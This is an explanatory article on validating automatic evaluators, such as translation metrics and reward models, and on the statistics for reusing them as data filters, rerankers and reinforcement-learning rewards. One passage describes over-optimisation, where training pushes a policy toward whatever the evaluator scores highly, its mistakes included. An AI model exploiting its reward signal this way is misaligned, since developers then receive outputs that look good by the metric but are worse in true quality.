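# Validating an automatic evaluator for one purpose and using it for another

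## How evaluators are validated, and the other jobs they are given

An automatic evaluator is a program or model that scores another system's output, such as a translation, a summary or a chatbot's answer. Developers use evaluators because human judgement is slow and expensive. The usual argument for trusting an evaluator is that its scores agree with those of human raters, but developers often then use the scores for purposes that this comparison did not cover.

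COMET-QE, a neural network that estimates how good a translation is, is a typical case. Its developers trained it on human ratings, and earlier studies had found that its scores correlate well with human judgement. Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, relied on that finding and used the scores at every stage of building a translation system. They sorted the 4.5 million sentence pairs of an English–German training set by COMET-QE score and kept the best 500,000. They had a model produce 100 candidate translations per sentence and kept the one that scored highest. They also trained the model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs receive a higher reward, and in some runs the reward was the COMET-QE score. Then they measured the results with six metrics, one of which was COMET-QE. Researchers call it metric interference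 when a system is judged with a metric that helped to build it, or with a close relative of that metric.

Evaluators are now ordinarily used for jobs other than the one they were validated for. Google's translation team used MetricX, which *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes as a regression model that predicts a quality score from the source text, a reference translation or both. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), the team used MetricX scores to choose source sentences and to pick from 128 machine translations of each, and made MetricX one of five rewards in reinforcement learning. The team also used MetricX as one of two automatic measures of the finished model, alongside a human evaluation in ten language pairs. In *Beyond Correlation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) complained that such jobs lacked dedicated tests, and that researchers had to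 search for suitable metrics and thresholds, often repeating the search when newer metrics appeared.

### How a correlation study works

A study of how well an evaluator agrees with people is called a meta-evaluation. The main venue for these studies in machine translation is the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Its organisers collect many systems' translations of the same source texts and have people rate the translations. Research teams run their evaluators on the same translations, and the organisers compute how well the two sets of scores agree. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compares 48 evaluators on 16 language pairs, with outputs from about 20 translation systems in each.

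Some of the 48 evaluators were metrics in the narrow sense, which researchers built to measure the quality of outputs. BLEU, the best known, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation. Other evaluators were general language models, such as GPT-4.1, that the organisers prompted for a score. This is usually called LLM-as-a-judge, and the model a language-model judge. An evaluator that scores a translation from the source text alone, without a reference, does quality estimation (QE). QE is especially useful for reuse because no reference exists yet when a system is translating a new sentence, and in a training corpus the "reference" is the text whose quality is in doubt.

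One of the most detailed forms of human rating is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) adapted for translation research in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. Professional translators read each segment (a sentence, or in recent WMT data a longer passage) in the context of its document. They mark up to five errors and give each a category and a severity. A major error adds 5 points and a minor error adds 1, so a translation with one wrong meaning and two clumsy phrases scores 7, and a perfect translation scores 0. Minor punctuation errors add only 0.1, and a segment too garbled to analyse scores 25. Some publications report the scores as negative numbers, so that higher is better.

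Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for major errors after testing weights from 1 to 10, because it best combined a stable ranking of translation systems with the ability to tell them apart. They therefore tuned even the human scoring method for one use, comparing systems. In 2025, WMT applied MQM to only two of its 16 language pairs. For the rest, raters marked errors and then gave a score from 0 to 100 on a slider.

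There are several ways to turn two columns of scores into one figure of agreement. Let $h_i$ be the human score of output $i$ and $m_i$ the evaluator's score. Pearson's correlation measures how nearly the points lie on a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy depend only on order. Take every pair of outputs and count the pairs that the evaluator and the humans put in the same order ($C$) and in opposite orders ($D$). Without ties,

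$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{C}{C+D}, \qquad \tau = 2 \cdot \text{accuracy} - 1,$$

so an accuracy of 75% and a tau of 0.5 are the same result.

Suppose four translations of one sentence have MQM penalties of 0, 1, 5 and 7, and an evaluator scores them 0.90, 0.92, 0.80 and 0.60. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, which gives an accuracy of 0.83 and a tau of 0.67. Pearson's correlation, with the penalties negated, is 0.93. These figures are respectable, but the evaluator gives the second-best translation the highest score. This error hardly matters to someone who wants to know roughly how good the translations are, but someone using the scores to choose the best one to publish would choose the wrong one.

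Pearson's correlation is also sensitive to outliers: one dreadful system in the pool can produce a high figure even if the evaluator cannot order the good ones. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) gives this as the reason why researchers introduced pairwise accuracy. Measures based on order discard the size of the differences, and they need a rule for ties, which are frequent when many translations contain no error at all. (Kendall's tau-b, the segment-level measure in IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, is a version of tau with a correction for ties.)

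The "outputs" in these formulas can be single segments or whole systems. Segment-level agreement compares the evaluator's and the humans' judgments of individual outputs. For system-level agreement, the organisers average each system's scores over the test set, then check whether the evaluator and the humans rank the systems in the same order. Averaging cancels much of the noise, so an evaluator can do well at the system level while misjudging many individual translations. In the WMT25 results of Lavie and colleagues, GPT-4.1 shared first place at the system level with an agreement of 0.849, but its segment-level agreement was only 0.489, lower than the 0.554 of chrF, a simple metric that counts shared character sequences.

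The results were different by 2026. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report from Tencent's translation team, reproduces WMT26 figures in which GPT-5.6 Sol beats chrF at both the system level (0.920 to 0.890) and the segment level (0.735 to 0.601). WMT had changed its segment-level statistic in the meantime, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to better models.

Segment-level agreement can be measured in two ways. A pooled correlation is computed over all outputs together, while a within-source correlation is computed separately over the outputs for each source text and then averaged. The two can differ widely, because an evaluator that distinguishes hard source texts from easy ones can have a good pooled correlation even if it is poor at distinguishing good translations of a given text from bad ones. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes both options and proposes another statistic,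 Pairwise Difference Pearson, which correlates the score differences between translations of the same segment. WMT adopted a slightly modified form of this statistic in 2026.

### Reward models and their validation

Chatbot developers mostly use a different kind of evaluator, the reward model. They train it on human preferences, mainly to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, and need it to cover many tasks at once. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models are closely related to metrics and that the two research communities have mostly ignored each other.

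The raw material is a set of preference pairs. A person sees a prompt $x$ and two answers, and marks the better one, $y_w$, and the worse one, $y_l$. To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two rewards:

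$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each get half the votes. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 gets 73% of the votes, and one whose reward is higher by 2 gets 88%. Training adjusts the network that computes $r$ to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs.

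Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to one prompt leaves all the formula's probabilities unchanged, which will matter for reuse. Preference pairs therefore show how answers to the same prompt compare, but not how an answer to one prompt compares with an answer to another. A reward model may still assign sensible reward levels across prompts, but the training objective does not enforce this.

To validate a reward model, developers usually hold back some preference pairs from training and count how often the model scores the preferred answer higher. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. This is pairwise accuracy within one input, and like any measure based on order, it counts a pair the model gets slightly wrong as much as one it gets badly wrong. The held-out answers also come only from the models available when people made their choices.

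### What the other jobs demand

*Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Machine Translation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2024) lists comparing whole systems as only one use of a translation metric. Measuring system-level agreement directly tests a metric for that use, but the other uses require something different from the scores.

A developer who filters training data with an evaluator keeps the examples that score above a threshold and discards the rest, so the threshold has to work across inputs. *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) started from 320,000 examples, each with successive drafts of a translation, and kept the 28,000 in which the MetricX score improved by at least 0.5 between the first draft and the last. The paper treats 0.5 as half a minor error in MQM, which is sound only if half a point means about the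 same for a news report as for a chat message, and for a nearly perfect translation as for a bad one. A correlation cannot show whether this holds, because Pearson's $r$ does not change if someone doubles every score and adds 3, and Kendall's tau does not change under any rescaling that preserves the order. WMT (2026) has added a task that comes closer to this use, in which entrants must say whether each segment is free of errors, so that a publisher could use it without further checks. This is a use-specific test, meaning a meta-evaluation built to imitate one particular use of an evaluator.

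Reranking, or best-of-N, needs the right top choice within one input. A system produces a set $\mathcal{Y}$ of $N$ candidates for the input $x$, and the developer keeps the one that the evaluator $M$ scores highest:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} M(x,y)$$

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding is a variant for metrics that require a reference. No human reference is available at this point, so each of the other candidates takes a turn as a stand-in, and the winner is the candidate that the metric $u$ finds most similar to the rest on average:

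$$\hat y_{\text{MBR}} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} u\big(y^{(j)}, y\big)$$

MBR decoding with 100 candidates takes about 10,000 comparisons, whereas plain reranking takes 100 scores. Both methods depend on how the evaluator orders the best few candidates for each input, not on how the level of its scores varies between inputs. An evaluator that is far too generous to every legal text therefore does no harm as a reranker, though it would fill a filtered corpus with bad legal translations. The candidates come from a single model and may resemble one another much more than the outputs of 20 rival systems in a WMT study do. MBR decoding also differs from the validation because the metric compares two machine translations, whereas the study gave it a human reference.

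A training reward has to stay informative while the outputs change. Filtering and reranking select from texts that already exist. In reinforcement learning, the model in training (the policy, written $\pi$) produces an output, the evaluator returns a reward, and the algorithm shifts the policy so as to raise the expected reward $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(x,y)]$. The next outputs are different because of the scores that the last ones received. After enough steps the evaluator is scoring texts unlike any that the human raters saw, and the algorithm has pushed the policy towards whatever earns high scores, mistakes of the evaluator included. Researchers express the distance travelled as the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model $\pi_0$,

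$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right],$$

which they measure in nats, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. It is zero at the start and grows as the outputs move away from those of the original model. When training pushes the evaluator's score up past the point where true quality stops rising or begins to fall, the result is over-optimisation.

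### Validity belongs to a use

Educational testing dealt with a similar problem long before anyone trained a model on a metric. In a chapter titled *Validity* (1989), the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that a validation supports the conclusions people draw from test scores and the actions they base on them, and that validity is not a property of the test. This became the profession's official view. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education, require a claim of validity to name the interpretation and the use it refers to, and reject the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test".

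An exam may predict first-year grades well enough to help with university admissions and still be a poor way to decide which of the admitted students should take a remedial algebra course. That decision depends on a cut-off and on whether the course helps the students who fall below it, and a correlation with grades justifies neither. Michael Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) sets out a procedure for justifying a proposed use. Whoever proposes the use first writes down the chain of inferences from the performance on the test to the score, from the score to a broader claim about the person, and from that claim to the decision. Then they check each link, starting with the doubtful ones. *The Concept of Validity* (2004), by Denny Borsboom and colleagues, argues that the word "validity" should be kept for the question of whether a test measures what it is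 meant to measure. This disagreement is about terminology, and a new use would still need its own justification on their account.

For automatic evaluators, the principle means that a correlation with human ratings supports only the use that the study imitated, commonly the comparison of finished systems. Every other use needs its own evidence, gathered under similar conditions to that use. A filter needs to be tested with a cut-off applied across many inputs, a reranker on choices among one model's candidates, and a reward on the outputs of a policy that has already moved away from its starting point.

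## What a published correlation predicts about a new use

Before running any test, a developer can use a published correlation in a short calculation to estimate the average improvement in quality from using an evaluator as a filter, a reranker or a reward. The calculation rests on strong assumptions, but it can rule out a hopeless plan, and it shows which of several published correlations is relevant.

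### From a correlation to an expected gain

Call the quality of an output $Q$ and the evaluator's score $M$, and rescale both so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that they are jointly normal with correlation $r$, which means that a plot of one against the other is an oval cloud of points, densest in the middle. (Real scores often depart from this shape, for instance by having heavier tails, and the departures do most damage when the evaluator supplies a reward.) The average quality of the outputs with a given score then lies on a straight line:

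$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid M=m] = r\,m$$

Any procedure that selects outputs by their scores alone therefore raises average quality by $r$ times the increase in the average score. We still need to work out how much each procedure raises the average score.

A filter keeps the outputs above a cut-off $z$, which make up a share $p$ of the total. With $\varphi$ for the normal density, whose derivative is $\varphi'(m) = -m\,\varphi(m)$, the average score of the survivors is

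$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid M>z] = \frac{1}{p}\int_z^\infty m\,\varphi(m)\,dm = \frac{\varphi(z)}{p}.$$

For the top 10%, $z$ is 1.28 and the ratio is 1.755, so the expected gain is $1.755\,r$ standard deviations of quality. The filter of Ramos and colleagues kept about 11% of the sentence pairs, so its ratio was 1.70.

In 1939 the personnel psychologists H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables for employers who hire by test score. The tables give the share of hires who would do the job satisfactorily, given the test's correlation with job performance, the share of applicants hired and the share of all applicants who would be satisfactory. If half of all applicants would be satisfactory and the correlation is 0.5, hiring the top-scoring tenth gives a workforce that is 84% satisfactory. A modest correlation can therefore help an employer a lot when it hires only a small share of applicants.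 In 1946 Hubert Brogden, a psychologist who worked for the US Army, showed that selecting by a test with correlation $r$ raises average performance by a fraction $r$ of the gain from perfect selection. An evaluator with a correlation of 0.5 therefore gives half the improvement that a perfect evaluator would give at the same cut-off.

For best-of-$N$, treat the candidates' scores as $N$ independent normal draws. The probability that all of them fall below $x$ is $\Phi(x)^N$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating gives the density of the highest score, and its average is

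$$e_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,N\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx.$$

The integral has no simple closed form for large $N$, but it is easy to compute numerically. Its value is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.766 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. The expected gain is $r\,e_N$, so increasing the number of candidates about sixfold, from 16 to 100, adds 42% to the gain.

In reinforcement learning the multiplier depends on how far the policy moves. For a given KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$, the policy with the highest expected score is an exponential reweighting, or tilt:

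$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda M(y)}}{Z}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the tilt and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, substitute the definition into the KL divergence. For any policy $\pi$ this gives

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[M] - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0) = \log Z - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*),$$

and the right-hand side is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. If the scores start out normal, the tilt multiplies $e^{-m^2/2}$ by $e^{\lambda m}$, which gives the same bell curve moved to the right by $\lambda$. The KL divergence between the two curves is $\lambda^2/2$. The average score has therefore risen by $\lambda = \sqrt{2 D_{\text{KL}}}$, and the expected gain in quality is $r\sqrt{2 D_{\text{KL}}}$. At 10 nats the multiplier is 4.47.

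| Use of the evaluator | Multiplier | Gain at r = 0.3 | Gain at r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top 50% | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Keep the top 10% | 1.755 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| Keep the top 1% | 2.67 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Best of 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Best of 16 | 1.766 | 0.53 | 1.06 |
| Best of 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Optimal policy at 1 nat | 1.41 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Optimal policy at 10 nats | 4.47 | 1.34 | 2.68 |

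The gains are in standard deviations of quality. The last row deserves much less trust than the others. Half of the outputs of the policy at 10 nats would score more than 4.47 standard deviations above the starting model's mean. In a validation set of 1,000 outputs from the starting model, the expected highest score is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance that any output reaches 4.47 is only about 0.4%. So the forecast extends a straight line into a region where nobody has compared the evaluator with human raters. By contrast, the same validation set has 100 examples in the region where a filter that keeps the top 10% works.

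Two practical matters come up when a developer puts a published figure into these formulas. The figure may be a Kendall's tau or a pairwise accuracy, and the formulas need Pearson's $r$. For jointly normal variables without ties,

$$r = \sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\,\tau\right) = \sin\!\left(\pi\,(\text{accuracy} - \tfrac12)\right),$$

so a reward model that picks the better of two answers 70% of the time has a correlation of about 0.59 with quality, and one that is right 75% of the time has 0.71. This holds only if the pairs are random draws from the outputs that the developer cares about. A benchmark that pairs good answers with conspicuously bad ones gives a higher accuracy, and the converted figure is then too optimistic.

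Human ratings are also noisy. In a comparison that *Hy-MT3* describes, ten annotators scored the same 651 translations from 0 to 100, and their scores for a single translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. This noise lowers $r$, so a published correlation alone may understate how useful an evaluator is. It also raises the standard deviation of the ratings, and if the noise is unrelated to the evaluator's scores, the two effects cancel exactly when the predicted improvement is calculated in rating points. Rating points are therefore safer to use than standard deviations. With $r = 0.3$ and ratings that have a standard deviation of 20 points, the candidate that the evaluator scores highest out of 16 should be 10.6 points better than an average one, however noisy the raters were.

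### Pooled and within-source correlation

The formulas give sensible forecasts only if $r$ comes from the kind of comparison the new use involves. For a reranker, that is the within-source correlation, and using the pooled correlation instead can badly inflate the forecast.

Split quality into a part that all translations of a source share (some texts are harder than others) and a part that distinguishes one translation from another, and split the evaluator's score in the same way. Suppose that each part accounts for half of the variance, in quality and in score alike. Suppose also that the evaluator is good at telling hard sources from easy ones, with a correlation of 0.9, and poor at telling good translations of a source from bad ones, with a correlation of 0.3. The pooled correlation is then

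$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \tfrac12 \times 0.9 + \tfrac12 \times 0.3 = 0.6,$$

which would look respectable in a publication. A developer who put 0.6 into the best-of-16 formula would expect a gain of 1.06 standard deviations. The reranker can use only the 0.3, so its gain is $0.3 \times 1.766 = 0.53$ within-source standard deviations. A within-source standard deviation is only $\sqrt{1/2} = 0.71$ of an overall one, which makes the gain 0.37 on the overall scale, about a third of the forecast.

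The same correction applies to reinforcement learning, because a policy can change its answers but not the prompts it receives. At 10 nats per prompt, the predicted gain for the evaluator in the example is 0.95 overall standard deviations, compared with 2.68 using the pooled correlation.

The pooled correlation of 0.6 is the right one to use for a filter if the corpus has one translation per source and resembles the validation data. Keeping the top 10% then gives the full gain of 1.05, but 0.79 of that comes from keeping texts that are easy to translate and only 0.26 from keeping better translations of a given text. Whether a developer wants to favor easy texts depends on what the corpus is for.

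Published studies increasingly report a within-source figure that fits the formulas. Pairwise Difference Pearson, the statistic from *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, pools the score differences between translations of the same source across all sources. Taking differences removes the part of the score that those translations share, so when each source has the same number of translations, the statistic exactly equals the within-source correlation in the worked example. Averaging separate Pearson correlations, one per source, is less reliable. Each correlation is based on perhaps 20 translations, and if all but one of them are perfect, a single trivial error becomes an extreme outlier.

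*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* also shows how much pooled and within-source correlations can differ on real data. Its evaluators include "sentinel metrics", which Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) designed in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* to lack information that a fair judge would need. One sentinel takes only the source text as input, so it gives every translation of a text the same score. It was trained on human ratings to predict which texts tend to get bad translations. On WMT's 2024 English–German data, its pooled correlation with human ratings was 0.262, which put it 13th of 26 evaluators, ahead of BLEU (0.149) and CometKiwi (0.229), a neural QE metric. Its within-source correlation was zero. By the formulas above, keeping the top 10% of translations by this sentinel's scores would raise average quality by 0.46 standard deviations, but using it to rerank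 translations of the same text would add nothing, regardless of the number of candidates.

Even a metric that takes the translation as input can learn the same cue in training. Perrella and colleagues found that WMT's procedure at the time favoured metrics trained to imitate human ratings, and they suspected that the leading ones relied on spurious correlations in their training data. Metrics' rankings also depend on how the translations are grouped when the correlation is computed. In the same English–German data, the QE metric metametrics_qe ranked fifth by pooled correlation but 19th by average correlation within sources, while COMET-22 rose from ninth to fourth. Someone using pooled correlation to choose between the two for reranking would have picked the wrong one.

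### Good translations, ties, outliers and later tasks

Grouping by source is only part of the correction, because correlations also fall when the outputs are similar in quality. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) reports rank correlations with MQM scores on WMT's 2023 English–German data, computed in three ways: over all translations, within each source, and within each source among translations without a major error.

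| Metric | Pooled | Within source | Within source, no major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-XL | 0.713 | 0.461 | 0.250 |
| MetricX-23-QE | 0.683 | 0.470 | 0.292 |
| GEMBA-MQM (based on GPT-4) | 0.614 | 0.462 | 0.368 |
| BLEU | 0.193 | 0.303 | 0.146 |

For xCOMET-XL, the best-of-16 forecast drops from 1.26 standard deviations to 0.81 and then to 0.44, and the standard deviation shrinks too. The top metric also changes, with GEMBA-MQM sixth on the pooled data but first among the good translations. BLEU is an exception because its correlation is higher within sources than overall. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to its original purpose, which was to compare several translations of the same text. They repeated the analysis on random subsets of equal size and ruled out smaller samples as the reason for the differences.

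The fall among good translations does not have to mean that the metrics are worse at judging them. Think of a score as quality plus noise. If the spread of quality shrinks to a fraction $u$ of what it was and the noise stays the same, a correlation of $r$ becomes

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}.$$

Halving the spread lowers a correlation of 0.46 to 0.25, which is about the drop that xCOMET-XL shows. The match is only suggestive, because these are rank correlations on data with many ties. Whatever causes the drop, the lower figure is the relevant one for a reranker whose candidates all come from one strong model.

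Training may help. Agrawal and colleagues note that most metrics learn to score one translation at a time, so their training does little to teach them to distinguish translations of the same source. Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post, in *PEAR*, trained a QE metric on the difference in human scores between two translations of one source, so that it predicts which is better and by how much. On the WMT24 benchmark, it beat otherwise matched QE metrics that scored a single translation.

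As translation systems improve, ties become a problem too. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, found that 53% of pairs of translations of the same source in the 2022 English–German data had equal human scores, mostly because neither translation had an error. Versions of Kendall's tau treat ties differently, and this alone can decide a metric's rank. MaTESe, a metric that gives the same score to 72% of pairs, ranked first under one version and 14th under another. The version that ranked it 14th counts a tie in the metric's scores as an error wherever the human raters saw a difference. MaTESe's first place was an artefact of tau-b, which has no value for a source whose translations all get the same score. Such sources drop out of the average, so MaTESe was averaged over 773 sources and its rival Metric-X over 1,133. On those 773, Metric-X did better, by 0.296 to 0.281.

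Deutsch and colleagues proposed an accuracy measure that gives credit for ties that human raters also saw:

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{eq}} = \frac{C + T}{\text{all pairs}},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs in the right order and $T$ the number that both the metric and the humans tie. Neural metrics almost never produce exact ties, so the procedure treats any difference below a threshold as a tie and picks the threshold that gives the metric its best result. MaTESe ranks fourth on this measure. It is a sensible way to compare metrics in general, but a reranker does not need the skill it rewards. Choosing one flawless translation over another does no harm, so pairs that the human raters tied have no bearing on reranking. A publisher who has to decide which translations can go out unchecked does need an evaluator that recognises when two translations are equally free of errors.

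At the system level, a metric's correlation with human ratings depends heavily on which systems took part. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, reanalysed the WMT 2019 results, where two of the 22 English–German systems were much worse than the rest. With all 22 included, YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with its source, had a correlation of 0.92. Without those two, its correlation fell to −0.01, and BLEU's fell from 0.97 to 0.81. Outliers can also make a good metric look poor. In Gujarati–English, YiSi-2 overrated a single poor system, and leaving that system out raised the metric's correlation from −0.57 to 0.82.

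Most developers want to know whether a new version of their system is better than the last one. This means comparing two systems of similar quality, and an evaluator's ability to identify a terrible system is of little use there. Correlations over only a few systems are unstable, so Mathur and colleagues doubted earlier work suggesting that metrics fail on the best systems in particular. In German–English, for example, BLEU's correlation with human scores was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four.

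A new use may change what counts as quality. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues, 2022) tested nine metrics on translations that another program then had to use. The program turned a question into a database query, found the answer to a question in a passage, or kept track of what a customer wanted in a dialogue. The researchers kept only the test items that the program got right in the original English, so that any failure had to come from the translation. In one example, a Chinese customer's request for Jamaican food in Cambridge was translated as a question about whether Cambridge had a good meal in Jamaica, which would make a search engine look in the wrong place. The metrics' scores, split into good and bad at a tuned threshold, correlated only weakly with the program's success. The best correlation for any metric was 0.234 for database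 queries, 0.137 for finding answers and 0.262 for dialogues.

Moghe and colleagues call any correlation under 0.3 negligible. That is a little harsh, because their statistic compares two yes-or-no variables, and splitting continuous variables into two categories lowers their correlation. If two jointly normal variables were each split at the median, an underlying correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.26. With uneven splits, the underlying correlation would have to be higher to produce the same figure. For the task of finding answers, even splits would imply an underlying correlation of only 0.21.

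### The WMT rankings of 2025 and 2026

The metrics in these studies are several years old, and language models now do much of the evaluation, but the newer results still depend on which comparison is made. The table shows the WMT25 figures from Lavie and colleagues beside the WMT26 figures reproduced in *Hy-MT3*. WMT25 ranks are in brackets, and evaluators share a rank if the organisers' tests found no significant difference between them.

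| Evaluator | WMT25, systems | WMT25, segments | WMT26, systems | WMT26, segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 (1) | 0.489 (18) | – | – |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 (2) | 0.352 (31) | – | – |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 (4) | 0.558 (1) | – | – |
| chrF | 0.789 (4) | 0.554 (2) | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 (9) | 0.539 (8) | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.526 (18) | 0.484 (20) | 0.724 | 0.426 |
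| Source-only sentinel | 0.509 (19) | 0.193 (37) | – | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 0.920 | 0.735 |

In 2025, language models were the best at evaluating whole systems, but older metrics that compare a translation with a reference did best on single segments. YiSi-1, which led at the segment level, uses a pretrained language model to measure similarity of meaning but is not trained on human ratings. Lavie and colleagues called the result surprising and in need of further analysis. They noted that the source texts were unusually hard and long, and that the range of languages was wider than before.

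Ties probably explain part of Claude 4's low segment-level ranking. WMT25 used the accuracy measure of Deutsch and colleagues, which credits an evaluator for tying a pair that the human raters also tied. The source-only sentinel ties every pair, so its score of 0.193 is the share of pairs that the raters tied. An evaluator that never tied and ordered pairs at random would get half of the remaining 81% right and score about 0.40. Claude 4 scored only 0.352, but a model that came second at ranking systems is unlikely to order translations worse than chance, so it probably gave the same score to many translations that the raters distinguished. This is a weakness in a reranker, but a milder one than the ranking suggests, because a tie at the top leaves the choice to chance, while a wrong order leads to a wrong choice.

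In the official 2026 results that *Hy-MT3* shows, a single evaluator, Gemini 3.6 Flash, now leads at both the system and segment levels. Under Pairwise Difference Pearson, WMT's new segment-level statistic, a tie counts as a predicted difference of zero, which lowers the score only slightly when the true difference is small. WMT had also begun showing annotators three translations of a segment at once, so their scores compare the translations more directly. Below first place, the ranking still depends on the level. ChrF and gemba-poly, a judge built on Llama 3.3, both beat COMET-22 on systems but trail it on segments. Gemba-poly scores 0.884 to COMET-22's 0.862 on systems, and 0.510 to its 0.610 on segments.

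The WMT26 segment figures are the best published starting point for choosing a reranker today. ChrF and COMET-22 cannot be used for plain reranking because they need a reference. Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol do not need one, and a correlation of 0.736 predicts a gain of 1.30 within-source standard deviations from 16 candidates, compared with 0.75 for CometKiwi-22. But the translations in that study came from many systems. If one model's candidates vary half as much and the evaluator's noise stays the same, the formula for a narrower spread lowers the correlation to 0.48 and the gain to 0.84 of the smaller standard deviations. In rating points, that gain is about a third of the original forecast.

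## Testing an evaluator as a filter for training data

A filter may pass too many items that people would call bad, or it may keep items that people like but that do little for the model in training. The evaluator's correlation with human ratings gives a rough idea of the first risk but doesn't measure the second, so a developer needs two tests. The first uses labelled examples to check that the evaluator separates good items from bad at the intended cut-off. The second trains small models on what the evaluator keeps and compares them with models trained on other data. It makes sense to run the first test first because it costs much less.

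### Separating good items from bad

In *Beyond Correlation*, Perrella and colleagues turned each translation metric into a classifier that passes a translation if the metric's score is at least $\tau$. They counted a translation as good if its MQM score was −4 or higher, which allows up to four minor errors but no major one. In a stricter version, they counted only near-perfect translations, with a score of −1 or higher. They chose −1 rather than 0 because even professional annotators often disagree about a single minor error.

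Precision ($P$) is the share of passed translations that are good, and recall ($R$) is the share of good translations that pass. The test combines them into one figure:

$$F = \frac{3}{2}\cdot\frac{P\,R}{\tfrac12 P + R}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{1}{F} = \frac23\cdot\frac1P+\frac13\cdot\frac1R$$

The second form shows that precision has twice the weight of recall. Perrella and colleagues chose this weighting because letting a bad translation into the training set usually does more harm than leaving out a good one. This is sensible for Chinese–English, where data is plentiful. For a language with little translated text, a developer might give recall more weight.

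On WMT's 2023 Chinese–English data, with the best possible cut-off for each metric, GEMBA-MQM had the highest F-score for separating good translations from bad ones, 81.6, and BLEURT-20 had the lowest of the main metrics, 75.8. Since 64% of the translations were good, a filter that discards nothing has a precision of 64%, a recall of 100% and an F-score of 72.8, so BLEURT-20 was only three points better than no filter. For separating near-perfect translations from the rest, the best F-score was 68.5 and the same baseline is 52.2. The best score was therefore 16.3 points above the baseline for near-perfect translations, compared with 8.8 points for good ones.

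Most of the bad translations that passed were not terrible. With the best metrics, they scored about three points below the human threshold on average, which is equivalent to three additional minor errors.

In practice, a developer has to choose the cut-off before seeing the data. For metrics that had not trained on WMT's 2022 ratings, Perrella and colleagues also chose the cut-off on the 2022 data and applied it to the 2023 data. They recommend MetricX-23-QE-XL for filtering, as the best openly available metric that needs no reference translation. Its best cut-off was −3.57 on the 2023 data but −5.45 on the 2022 data. Using the 2022 cut-off on the 2023 data lowered its F-score only from 79.6 to 78.6, but the precision and recall figures imply that the share of bad translations that passed the filter rose from 42% to 59%.

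The two years differ in their translation systems, source texts and annotators, and any of these could change the best cut-off. It also depends partly on the share of good translations in the pool, because a lax cut-off gets a high F-score when there are few bad translations to remove. Perrella and colleagues found that the best cut-off also varied between language pairs, and they advise estimating it from as much annotated data as possible.

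Many developers avoid the problem by keeping a fixed share of the pool, such as the top-scoring half. This protects them if all the scores drift up or down, but not if the pool has fewer good examples than they think. If only 20% of a pool is good, at least 60% of the top half must be bad, however accurate the evaluator is.

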